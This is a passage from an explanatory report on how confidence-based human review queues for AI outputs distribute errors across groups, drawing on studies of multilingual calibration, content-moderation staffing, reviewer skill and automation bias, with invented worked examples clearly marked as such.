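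Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above zero, so that 84% of its answers are right. If the model withholds every answer within one standard deviation of zero, 96% of the remaining answers are right. Suppose another group's curve is centred a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, so that 40% of its answers are right. With the same threshold, only 32% of its remaining answers are right, because a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones lies far from zero.

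For a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, the paper proves that a higher threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if at least half of its answers are right to begin with, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The result fits CelebA, where accuracy in the worst group started below 50%. The theorem doesn't cover the worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays, which started above 50% but had lopsided distributions with a long tail of confident errors.

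A second result, about the gap between groups, is that a threshold can do at least as well by the worst group as the group-agnostic curve only if the ratio of that group's share of answers with confidence near zero to the other groups' share is at least the ratio of their error rates. If B's error rate is five times A's, its share of very doubtful outputs must be at least five times A's. The running example with scores roughly met this condition, since 40% of B's outputs were doubtful but only 6.7% of A's, and reviewing them cut the ratio of error rates from five to three. In Jones and colleagues' simulations with bell curves, groups rarely met the condition.

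The accuracy gap before any review therefore matters a great deal, and the researchers tried to close it by training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Groups then had similar accuracy from the start. The worst group's accuracy improved consistently as the threshold rose, at about the rate of the group-agnostic curve, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, and an organisation that buys its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it this way.

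### From unreviewed answers to residual error

These accuracy figures cover only the answers that the model gives by itself, so they leave out the errors that reached a person. Suppose a group has error rate e, and a share R of its errors goes to reviewers, who correct every error they see. The group's residual error is then e × (1 − R), which can fall even while the accuracy of the unreviewed answers gets worse. For example, if a model is wrong about 60 of 100 photographs, reviewers might check the 40 least confident answers and correct 20 errors. Of the 60 unreviewed answers, 40 are wrong. That is an error rate of 67%, compared with 60% for all 100 answers before review, but only 40 of the 100 photographs still have a wrong answer.

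In the running example, suppose the confidence scores identify errors much better in group A than in group B. The 1,000 least confident outputs contain 60% of A's errors and 25% of B's. Reviewers then correct 216 errors in A and 50 in B. The table compares this plan with others, using the same invented error rates.

| Plan | Errors left in A | Errors left in B | Total | Residual error in A | Residual error in B |
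|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 360 | 200 | 560 | 4% | 20% |
| Same rate in both groups | 324 | 180 | 504 | 3.6% | 18% |
| Least confident first | 144 | 150 | 294 | 1.6% | 15% |
| As many corrections, in proportion to errors | 189 | 105 | 294 | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| All reviews for B, at random | 360 | 0 | 360 | 4% | 0% |

Ranking by confidence leaves 294 errors, compared with 504 under an even rate. It also lowers the share of B's outputs that are wrong from 18% to 15%. But most of the benefit goes to A, which someone looking only at the total could miss. B's remaining error rate is now more than nine times A's, up from five times, and that ratio alone could lead someone to conclude that the queue has harmed B.

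B would do worse than under an even 10% rate only if the queue held less than 10% of its errors. This could happen with scores as misleading as those on CelebA, but it will not happen with a score that is merely weaker in one group. The fourth plan applies the idea behind the group-agnostic curve to residual error by correcting the same share of errors in each group. Compared with that plan, using the confidence scores leaves 45 more errors in B and 45 fewer in A. Giving B all the reviews would eliminate its residual error but would leave 66 more errors overall.

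### Vision-language models

The classifiers in the 2020 study were each trained for one task. Many current systems instead use a general vision-language model, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three such models without further training. They used the Waterbirds photographs and NICO++, which contains 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass or dim light. On Waterbirds, they tested the models with descriptions that used only the two general names and with descriptions that used 200 species names. The models were more accurate with the species names.

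The first measure of confidence was the difference between the scores of the two best-matching classes. The table shows the highest error rate of any group on the answered photographs as target coverage fell from 90% to 70%.

| Model | Waterbirds, general names | Waterbirds, species names | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% to 60.8% | 30.6% to 24.0% | 18.0% to 6.6% |
| LAION CLIP | 73.0% to 78.6% | 30.0% to 21.4% | 14.9% to 5.3% |
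| SigLIP | 51.2% to 52.7% | 6.7% to 3.5% | 6.6% to 1.4% |

Error in the worst group rose in all three cases where it started above 50% and fell in all six where it started below. Jones and colleagues' theorem has the same dividing line, although these models' margins may not be symmetric. Rising error, the most alarming result from 2020, therefore still occurs with newer models, but mainly for groups that the model gets wrong more often than right. An organisation that knows of such a group should probably not use the model's answers for it at all.

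The choice of score also mattered. When Sahoo and colleagues used the maximum logit, which is only the best-matching class's own score, the worst group's error on Waterbirds with general names no longer rose. For OpenAI CLIP, it fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.4%. With species names and 80% target coverage, the gap between overall coverage and the least-answered group's coverage shrank from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. However, overall error was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher.

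To find out why, the researchers pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. The difference between the top two scores generally changed more when they replaced a water background with a land one than when they replaced one land background with another. So the difference partly measured whether the bird matched its background.

On NICO++, however, the maximum logit raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and overall error by about 4 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared it with a crude alternative, adding random noise to the original score. Enough noise always evens out coverage, because a completely random score covers all groups at the same rate, but it also makes the score less useful for finding errors. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, the maximum logit was no better than adding noise. The groups in these tests were backgrounds and settings, not people, so the results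 don't show which score would be fairer to patients or customers.

Equal coverage may not be the right aim for a review queue. The paper proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is unrelated to group membership. In the running example, reviewers using such a score would see only a tenth of B's outputs, although B's are five times as likely to be wrong.

### Tests across languages

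Language models show both failures, sometimes in the same language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in 14 languages. The models give a probability for each option in a fixed list, such as "harmful" or "not harmful" for a message. Across the 13 languages other than English, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

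The researchers then set each model's threshold so that 95% of its accepted English answers were right, and used the same threshold in the other languages. In Tamil, only 90% of accepted answers were right. Coverage, the share of answers accepted, was 85% in English and 80% in Tamil. If people corrected all the rest, about 4% of all English answers and 8% of all Tamil answers would still be wrong. Tamil answers would get slightly more review, but not nearly enough to make up for the extra errors.

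Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a different balance in three commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They sent each system 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and accepted answers with at least 90% confidence. OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, correctly interpreted a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Reviewers would therefore have received the correct Swahili and Javanese answers.

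Among requests that a system interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, the gap was 25 to 33 points, so translation into other languages can't be the only cause. Translating requests into English before the system processed them cut the gap in the main test to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

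These extra reviews may not have been wasted. By the study's figures, gpt-6-luna would send 64% of Swahili requests and 41% of English ones to human reviewers, and its answer would be wrong in about half of the Swahili requests it sent and 46% of the English ones. With the other two systems, too, reviewers would find errors slightly more often in Swahili. Reviewing many correct Swahili answers is a poor use of the budget only if checks in other languages would find more errors, and on average they would not. Swahili speakers are still worse off when correct answers to their requests are held back.

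The extra review can reverse the gap in errors that remain after review. With gpt-6-luna, 5.1% of accepted answers were wrong in English and 8.1% in Javanese, but the system accepted 59% of English requests and only 27% of Javanese ones. If reviewers corrected every wrong answer the system did not accept, 3.0% of English requests and 2.2% of Javanese ones would still end with a wrong answer. This assumes an unlimited budget and reviewers who read Javanese as well as English.

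### Average calibration and ranking

Organisations often test confidence with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of outputs with similar confidence. This measure can miss both failures. For gpt-6-luna, the calibration error in other languages was always within 1.8 points of the English value, but coverage was up to 32 points lower.

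A queue depends on how well confidence ranks outputs. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. In Du and colleagues' tests, it averaged 89.5% for English and 85.3% for the same questions in Tamil. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports much lower AUROCs, between 51% and 62%, for four older open models on exam questions in languages with little training data.

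Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still do a poor job of ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found, contrary to its hypothesis, that one model was better calibrated in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian on two of three datasets, with no significant difference on the third. The model's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the regional languages, so each review would remove fewer errors. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes that a model can achieve a low calibration error after adjustment just by being uncertain about everything.

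Checking the ranking separately in each group isn't enough either, because a review queue ranks outputs from different groups together. Suppose a confidence score gives A's wrong outputs 50% and its right ones 60%, and gives B's wrong outputs 70% and its right ones 90%. The ranking is perfect within each group, but reviewers who start with the lowest scores would check all of A's outputs, right and wrong, before reaching B's first error.

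Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for this problem in 11,019 answers from one language model to questions from four tasks. They compared 35 confidence scores in pairs. In 239 pairs, one score ranked errors better than the other within every task, but in 66 of those pairs, it ranked them worse for some mixture of the tasks. The number of reversals depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Of 62 reversals found in one half of the data, only 13 appeared in the other half under all three ways of marking.

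Converting each score to a rank within its own task removed all 66 reversals. But in a review queue, ranking outputs within each group gives every group the same share of reviews, so B gets no more than A even though B's error rate is 20% and A's is 4%. An organisation that ranks within groups has to divide the budget between them by some other means, such as measured error rates.

Another option is to adjust the scores separately for each language, but this requires labels. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy and got 93.7% on new questions when they set thresholds using 50 labelled questions per language, and 94.7% when they used 200. Meeting the target also required more review, with coverage in Tamil falling to 60%. Developers can also reduce the problem during training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training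 models to follow instructions made them overconfident in languages with little data without making them more accurate. It recommends label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty.

### Using part of the budget to test the queue

An organisation can check whether to trust the confidence scores by spending a few reviews comparing the existing queue with an alternative. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) presents a way to do this for software that detects attacks on computer networks. Such software often mistakes a new type of attack for harmless activity with high confidence, so new attacks are like a group whose errors never reach the queue.

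The PairAudit method starts with the least confident outputs, as usual. It then lists possible replacements for about a third of the queue. These are outputs whose predictions differ from those of connected devices in a way that is unusual for that kind of device. For example, a busy server often differs from its neighbours, so a difference there is less suspicious.

To test the new list, the method pairs each possible replacement with an output it would displace. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, it proposes 333 replacements. Reviewers first check 25 randomly chosen pairs, which takes 50 reviews. A pair counts for the new list if only the replacement is wrong, and for the old queue if only the displaced output is wrong. If the estimated chance that the remaining replacements would correct more errors is at least 95%, and at least three pairs have counted for one side or the other, the method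 adopts them all. If the chance is below 5%, it keeps the old queue. Otherwise reviewers check more pairs, up to about half of the budget.

The test reviews correct errors, but they also count towards the budget, so 25 outputs from the rest of the queue go unreviewed. In the researchers' experiments, the budget covered 10% of the outputs, and each experiment used a type of attack that was not in the software's training data.

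| Dataset and new attack | Errors corrected, least confident first | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Share of budget used to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 5.7% |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 5.1% |
| TON, XSS | 383 | 463 | 6.9% |

Reviewers corrected between 21% and 77% more errors. On X-IIoTID, they corrected 461 more errors on the new attack but 121 fewer on familiar activity.

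The test also limits the damage from a bad proposal. On a network of physicists who had written papers together, the proposed replacements were worse than the original queue, and the method rejected them after 66 reviews. Reviewers corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 if they had used only the original queue and 863 if they had adopted the replacements untested.

Tao and Jiang assume that every review costs the same and that reviewers make no mistakes, and they chose the four datasets after the fact. An older method called Trust Score, which checks whether an output resembles known examples of its predicted class, corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four datasets. But it did worse than ranking by confidence on the other two, and it has no built-in test to warn an organisation of this.

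### Settling the question for one system

The same kind of comparison works for groups. In the running example, suppose the 1,000 least confident outputs include 200 of B's and contain 25% of B's errors. B's other 800 outputs then contain 150 errors, an error rate of 19%. Suppose also that the last 300 places in the queue go to A's outputs, 10% of which are wrong. Giving those places to a random selection of B's unreviewed outputs would correct about 56 errors instead of 30. The total number of errors left would fall from 294 to 268. B's remaining error rate would fall from 15% to 9.4%, while A's would rise only from 1.6% to 1.9%.

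The organisation can find this out by comparing how often reviewers find errors in the lowest-priority outputs they still review with how often they find errors in a random sample of a group's unreviewed outputs. Its normal reviews already provide the first rate. About 150 random checks of B's unreviewed outputs would usually be enough to tell 19% from 10%, and would take about two weeks at ten a day. If the rate in the random sample is higher, the scores understate that group's errors, and moving reviews to the group corrects more errors in total. If it is lower, only a guarantee for the group would justify the move.

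Detecting low confidence in correct outputs takes even less extra work, because these outputs are already in the queue. If reviewers find an error in 10% of A's outputs near the bottom of the queue but in only 2% of B's, the confidence scores for B are too low, and B's outputs should move down. The comparison should use outputs near the cut-off, since averages over the whole queue are little help in identifying which outputs are only just worth reviewing.

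Some groups are hard to sample because nobody can identify their members before a review. In Jones and colleagues' X-ray data, the worst group was patients who had fluid around the lung but no support device. The hospital can see which X-rays show no device, but not which of those patients have fluid that the model missed. It can instead randomly check X-rays that show no device and that the model marked as clear, since those would include the missed patients.

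The checks need real inputs and careful reviewers. Du and colleagues found that models did better on test questions translated by a language model than on the same questions translated by people, in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test, using machine translations cut the apparent loss of accuracy in Tamil from 15.3 points to 6.2. Some confident errors may also be labeling mistakes. Jones and colleagues looked at 20 very confident answers from two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy had dropped unexpectedly, and found that 17 of the original labels were wrong.

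A result for one model may not hold for its replacement. In Du and colleagues' tests, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. If an organisation switched from one of those 17 to a Qwen3.8 model, the system's confident errors for Tamil speakers could multiply while its English results stayed the same. The organisation should therefore repeat the random checks whenever it changes models.

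## Are there capable reviewers for every group?

Sending outputs for human review helps only if the reviewers can correct them. An organisation may know which of its Tamil outputs are likely to be wrong, but if none of its reviewers reads Tamil, sending more of those outputs for review will fix very few errors. Reviewers who read Tamil may still miss errors or accept whatever the system suggests.

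Some of the best figures on the supply of reviewers come from content moderation, because the EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms publish how many moderators they have for each language.

### Moderators by language

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used these reports to compare YouTube, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. The researchers averaged the moderator counts each platform published between the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2024. If a platform listed no moderators for an official EU language, they counted zero. They compared these counts with the amount of content in each language, using 375 million posts from X and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers used native speakers' labels to correct for its mistakes.

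YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million of X's EU users (14%) had no moderator for their national language, along with 8 million of LinkedIn's (16%) and 7 million of Snapchat's (7%). Not everyone posts in their national language, however. *Language Disparities* found that the languages X left without moderators made up an average of only 31% of posts in the countries where they are official.

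Even when a language had moderators, their number often had little to do with the amount of content. In one early report, according to the Daily Dot, X listed 2,294 moderators for the EU, including 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian. Over the whole period, X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Portuguese had 9% as many per post, and Arabic and Spanish had 7%, or about two per million daily posts. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. YouTube did much better, with more moderators relative to content for most EU languages than for English. But languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, averaged 55% of the English level.

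These ratios are approximate. The posts from X all date from one day in September 2022, well before the first moderator counts, and staffing has changed since. TikTok, for example, has put hundreds of UK moderation jobs at risk, according to The Media Leader. Most platforms published counts only for EU languages, so the study can't show how many moderators read Tamil or Swahili. Arabic isn't an official EU language either, although a College of Europe policy brief estimates that about five million people in the EU speak it.

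Moderator counts also can't show a group's error rate. A language with few moderators may have few errors if its automatic filter works well and harmful posts are rare. The counts also don't show how many posts each moderator checks or how often they are right.

Counting moderators by language can hide differences within a language. A moderator from Cairo may not follow a joke in Moroccan dialect, but a platform that reports only "Arabic" would count that moderator as covering it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua by interviewing users, moderators, company staff and campaigners, and surveying 562 frequent social media users. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes how, in languages of the Global South, harmful posts stay up and moderation systems remove harmless ones. Interviews can reveal such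 failures but not how common they are, since people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part.

### What platforms report about accuracy

Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports to use the EU's common template, which cover the second half of 2025. Of the eight platforms they studied, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. LinkedIn gave them for 22, although the paper elsewhere lists it as reporting by country. X gave them for 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

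Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Without that information, a platform can't easily send a post to someone who reads the language.

The overall figures show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, but a recall of only 52%, meaning its systems caught about half of the posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be true if such posts are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter that misses half of them and makes no other mistakes still classifies 99.95% of posts correctly. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which is so low that the company may have calculated it unusually.

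These figures come from the platforms themselves and describe automated systems, not moderators. To work out the residual error for Portuguese, for instance, researchers would also need to know how many of the filter's mistakes reach a moderator and how many of those the moderator corrects.

### What existing staff could achieve

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated how much hate speech human moderators could deal with in each language. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 Twitter posts, which were in eight languages and all from the same day in September 2022. The researchers then simulated a review queue that ranked posts by a classifier's hate score and by how many likes, replies and shares they received in the first ten minutes.

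With the moderator numbers X later reported, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful posts across the six languages with published counts. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

About 1,000 moderators could have prevented much of the engagement with hate in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Languages differed in how much people posted and how well the classifiers ranked the posts, and the classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. When the ranking is poor, reviewers have to check more posts to find the same number of errors. Arabic therefore needed more moderators per post than English, but it had far fewer.

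Tonneau and colleagues assumed a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. At that wage, preventing 80% of the engagement would cost about $21 million a year for German, 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, and 7.9% of revenue for all eight languages together. Real costs may be lower, because they simulated a slower review process than platforms probably use. However, they simulated only text posts from a single day and assumed that moderators act soon after a post appears.

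The company's results were much worse than its staffing would suggest. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful posts had gone. Tonneau and colleagues found no link between a post's language and its chance of removal, so hateful posts in English seem to have been no more likely to disappear, even though English had far more moderators per post. Hateful posts are so rare that this test could detect only large differences, and the moderator counts come from the following year. Even so, it would be a mistake to infer a language's error rate from the size of its team, because reviewers can reduce a group's errors only if the organisation gives them those errors to review.

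### Judging posts in translation

An organisation with no reviewers for a language can give other reviewers a translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people read objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin and in English translation, and judged whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking readers judged the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. According to the study, relying on automatic translation can lead Facebook to remove posts wrongly or mishandle harmful ones.

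A difference between two sets of readers doesn't show which of them is right. The readers probably differed in culture as well as in the text they saw, and both may have contributed to the difference. Having Mandarin speakers who are fluent in English also judge the translations would help separate these causes. Professional moderators might also do better than survey participants, since they are trained and can often see the conversation around a post.

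Translation is likely to work better for some tasks than for others. In Yao and colleagues' voice-assistant tests, translating requests into English almost closed the gap in confidence between languages. A request for the time loses little in translation, but an insult may depend on a pun or a local reference.

Reviewers who misread a translation can also spoil a correct output. In the running example with confidence scores, whose figures are invented, 40% of group B's doubtful outputs are wrong. Suppose reviewers who work from translations fix half of these errors but also spoil 10% of the correct outputs. Each review then removes an average of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 errors. Only 6.7% of B's confident outputs are wrong, so each review of those by the same people would add about 0.06 errors on average. An organisation that has to use translations should therefore use them only for the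 outputs most likely to be wrong.

### Differences in skill between reviewers

It is easy to check whether a reviewer reads Portuguese, but other skills are less obvious. In face recognition, for example, software often suggests possible matches and a person checks them, but people vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart.

*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and algorithmic judgements of how similar faces are. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the study covered six commercial and open-source systems, and nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face-recognition ability. People who scored higher tended to agree more with the systems. Agreement sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but the pattern varied between systems. According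 to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, the participant's own race also mattered.

However, the comparison shows whether people and software rate the same faces as similar, not how many wrong matches a reviewer would catch. A skilled reviewer whose ratings are close to the software's might make some of the same mistakes. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better than a particular model, and that people need testing just as models do.

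People usually recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. *Perceptual Tuning Through Contact* (Davis, 2020) studied this in 583 white participants, including 45 "super-recognisers" with exceptional ability. The difference was generally smaller among people with a better memory for faces. An organisation could therefore choose reviewers by testing them, but the test should include faces from every group whose matches they will check, because a reviewer's average score, like a model's, can hide poor results for one group.

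### Reviewers who accept the system's mistakes

A reviewer may be able to correct an error but leave it because the system seems competent. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Teachers could work out the fair mark, 8 in one version and 2 in the other, from a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The researchers chose at random whether to tell teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI grader.

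| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues call this the "grading fairness gap", but it isn't a gap between groups of pupils. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. Without adjustment, it widened the gap by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

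Teachers left large errors under both labels. The suggested mark was three points out, and teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points out on average, even though they could work out the right mark from a list of correct answers. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between these teachers and others are uncertain. Teachers rarely have such a list in real marking, and Goulas and colleagues note that not having one could make them rely on the AI more or less.

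The results suggest that reviewers may correct some kinds of mistake less often than others. This matters because an AI system can make different kinds of mistake for different groups, as with the chest X-ray model that Yang and colleagues studied. If doctors correct false alarms more reliably than missed findings, the group with more missed findings will have more errors left after review, even if both groups had the same error rate before it.

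In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems that preferred some racial groups. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices mirrored the AI's preferences, even when these were moderate. Human review therefore did little to protect the applicants the AI disadvantaged. The recommendations were simulated and no real jobs were at stake, so recruiters might behave differently at work.

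Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, tested this with physicians who classified heart sounds. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures. The researchers reduced the reliability of the physicians' AI aid from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The 48 physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

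In the last stage, every suggestion was wrong, and the physicians still corrected more than half of the errors. But an aid that is always wrong should be easier to distrust than one that is wrong a fifth of the time.

Requiring some of the physicians to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing, didn't improve their performance. In the last stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the aid failed more abruptly than most real systems do. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many cases, because individual doctors may not notice a failure. A failure that affects only one group would probably be even harder to notice, since a doctor who sees few patients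 from that group would find the system right most of the time.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians. Those who received some wrong advice from a language model scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no errors. The trial had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

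Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they had case information that the AI lacked. An organisation may therefore gain more by giving reviewers a patient's history, or the rest of a conversation, than by telling them to be more sceptical of the system.

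### Better reviewers or a better queue

Reviewing more of a group's outputs helps only in proportion to the share of errors that reviewers fix. If that share is low enough, reviewing another group's outputs does more good. A low share also limits how far review can reduce a group's errors, whatever the budget. In the running example, 20% of group B's outputs are wrong. If reviewers fix half of the errors they see, 10% of outputs will still be wrong even if they check every one. To get B's residual error down to 3%, the organisation would need reviewers who fix at least 85% of the errors.

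The table uses the version of the example with confidence scores. Each row shows the plan that corrects the most errors with 1,000 reviews a day, assuming that reviewers fix every error they see in group A and never spoil a correct output. The figures are invented.

| Reviewers available for B | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Errors corrected | Residual error in A | Residual error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
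| Enough, and they fix every error | 600 | 400 | 400 | 1.3% | 4% |
| Enough, but they fix half of the errors | 600 | 400 | 320 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Enough for 50 reviews a day, and they fix every error | 950 | 50 | 265 | 1.3% | 18% |

In the second row, no change to the queue would correct more errors, because each review of B's doubtful outputs removes 0.2 errors on average and a review of any output outside the queue would remove at most 0.033. But training B's reviewers to fix three-quarters of the errors would add 40 corrections a day, and training them to fix every error would add 80.

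In the third row, the organisation has enough reviewers in total, but few can read B's outputs. The rest have finished A's doubtful outputs and are now checking its confident ones, where they find about one error in every 70 reviews. Someone who could read B's doubtful outputs would find an error in 40% of them, about 28 times as often. If the organisation replaced some of its other reviewers with such people and moved 350 reviews a day from A to B, it would correct 135 more errors a day. Until then, the existing reviewers could use those 350 reviews to check translations of B's doubtful outputs. At the success rates assumed earlier for translations, this would remove about 49 errors a day, compared with 5 if they kept checking A's confident outputs.

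Combining several people's judgements can help when individual reviewers are weak. Tonneau and colleagues recommend having more than one person independently review the same post, together with training and clear guidelines. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer is right 60% of the time. If one person reviews each output, the reviews fix 24 errors and create 24 new ones. If three people review each output and the majority decides, the result is right about 65% of the time, and the 300 reviews remove about 5 errors overall.

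Checking each output three times wastes effort when reviewers are good. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, 300 reviews of different outputs remove 60 errors, while checking 100 outputs three times each removes only about 30. These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which they won't if all three read the same bad translation.

An organisation may not realise that its reviewers are missing a group's errors, because the same reviewers will miss them in random checks too. The group will then seem to need fewer reviewers than it does. Neely suggests adding known errors to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch, much as some Welsh laboratories did with known positive smears. If reviewers catch about half of a group's errors, estimating their success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors for that group. At five a day,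 this would take almost three weeks. Planting correct outputs too would show how often reviewers wrongly change them. Someone who knows the right answers has to prepare the test, so an organisation with no expert for a group will have to bring one in.

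## Is being reviewed a benefit or a burden?

The calculations so far count a review as help for the person concerned. But that person may also have to wait longer, send in more documents or answer more questions than someone whose case passes automatically. Sending more of group B's outputs to reviewers could therefore lower B's error rate but leave many people in B worse off.

Whether a review helps the person depends largely on what would happen without it. A second radiologist who rereads a scan marked as clear may find a cancer, and the patient usually loses little, apart from an occasional needless recall. A loan applicant whom the system has refused also has little to lose from a review. But if the system would have paid a benefit claim at once, a review can only delay or stop the payment. The public gains when staff stop a fraudulent payment, but an honest claimant gains nothing from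 the wait.

Review can even be a privilege. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how Meta treated posts by selected users, such as celebrities and business partners. If its systems judged that such a post broke the rules, the post stayed up until people reviewed it, whereas most users' posts came down straight away. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. The delay benefited the listed users, while any harm from their posts fell on other people. Depending on the period, reviewers found that 30% to 90% of the posts broke no rule, so the extra check often prevented a wrongful removal that an ordinary user would have suffered.

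### Measured waits

In a 2026 opinion piece, *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, the mathematics educator do Nascimento warned that public services could develop a fast lane for cases the AI recognises and a slow lane for everyone else. People with irregular incomes, mixed documents or an unfamiliar way of writing might wait longest. The article doesn't measure any waits, and few organisations publish waiting times for each group.

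The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to refer risky requests for advances to staff, who approve or reject them. Advances are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model referred and staff approved, and zero for requests that no fraud control had picked out. DWP doesn't break the delay down by group or report the longest waits, but it does show who gets referred. In the table, a value of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

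| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that staff rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
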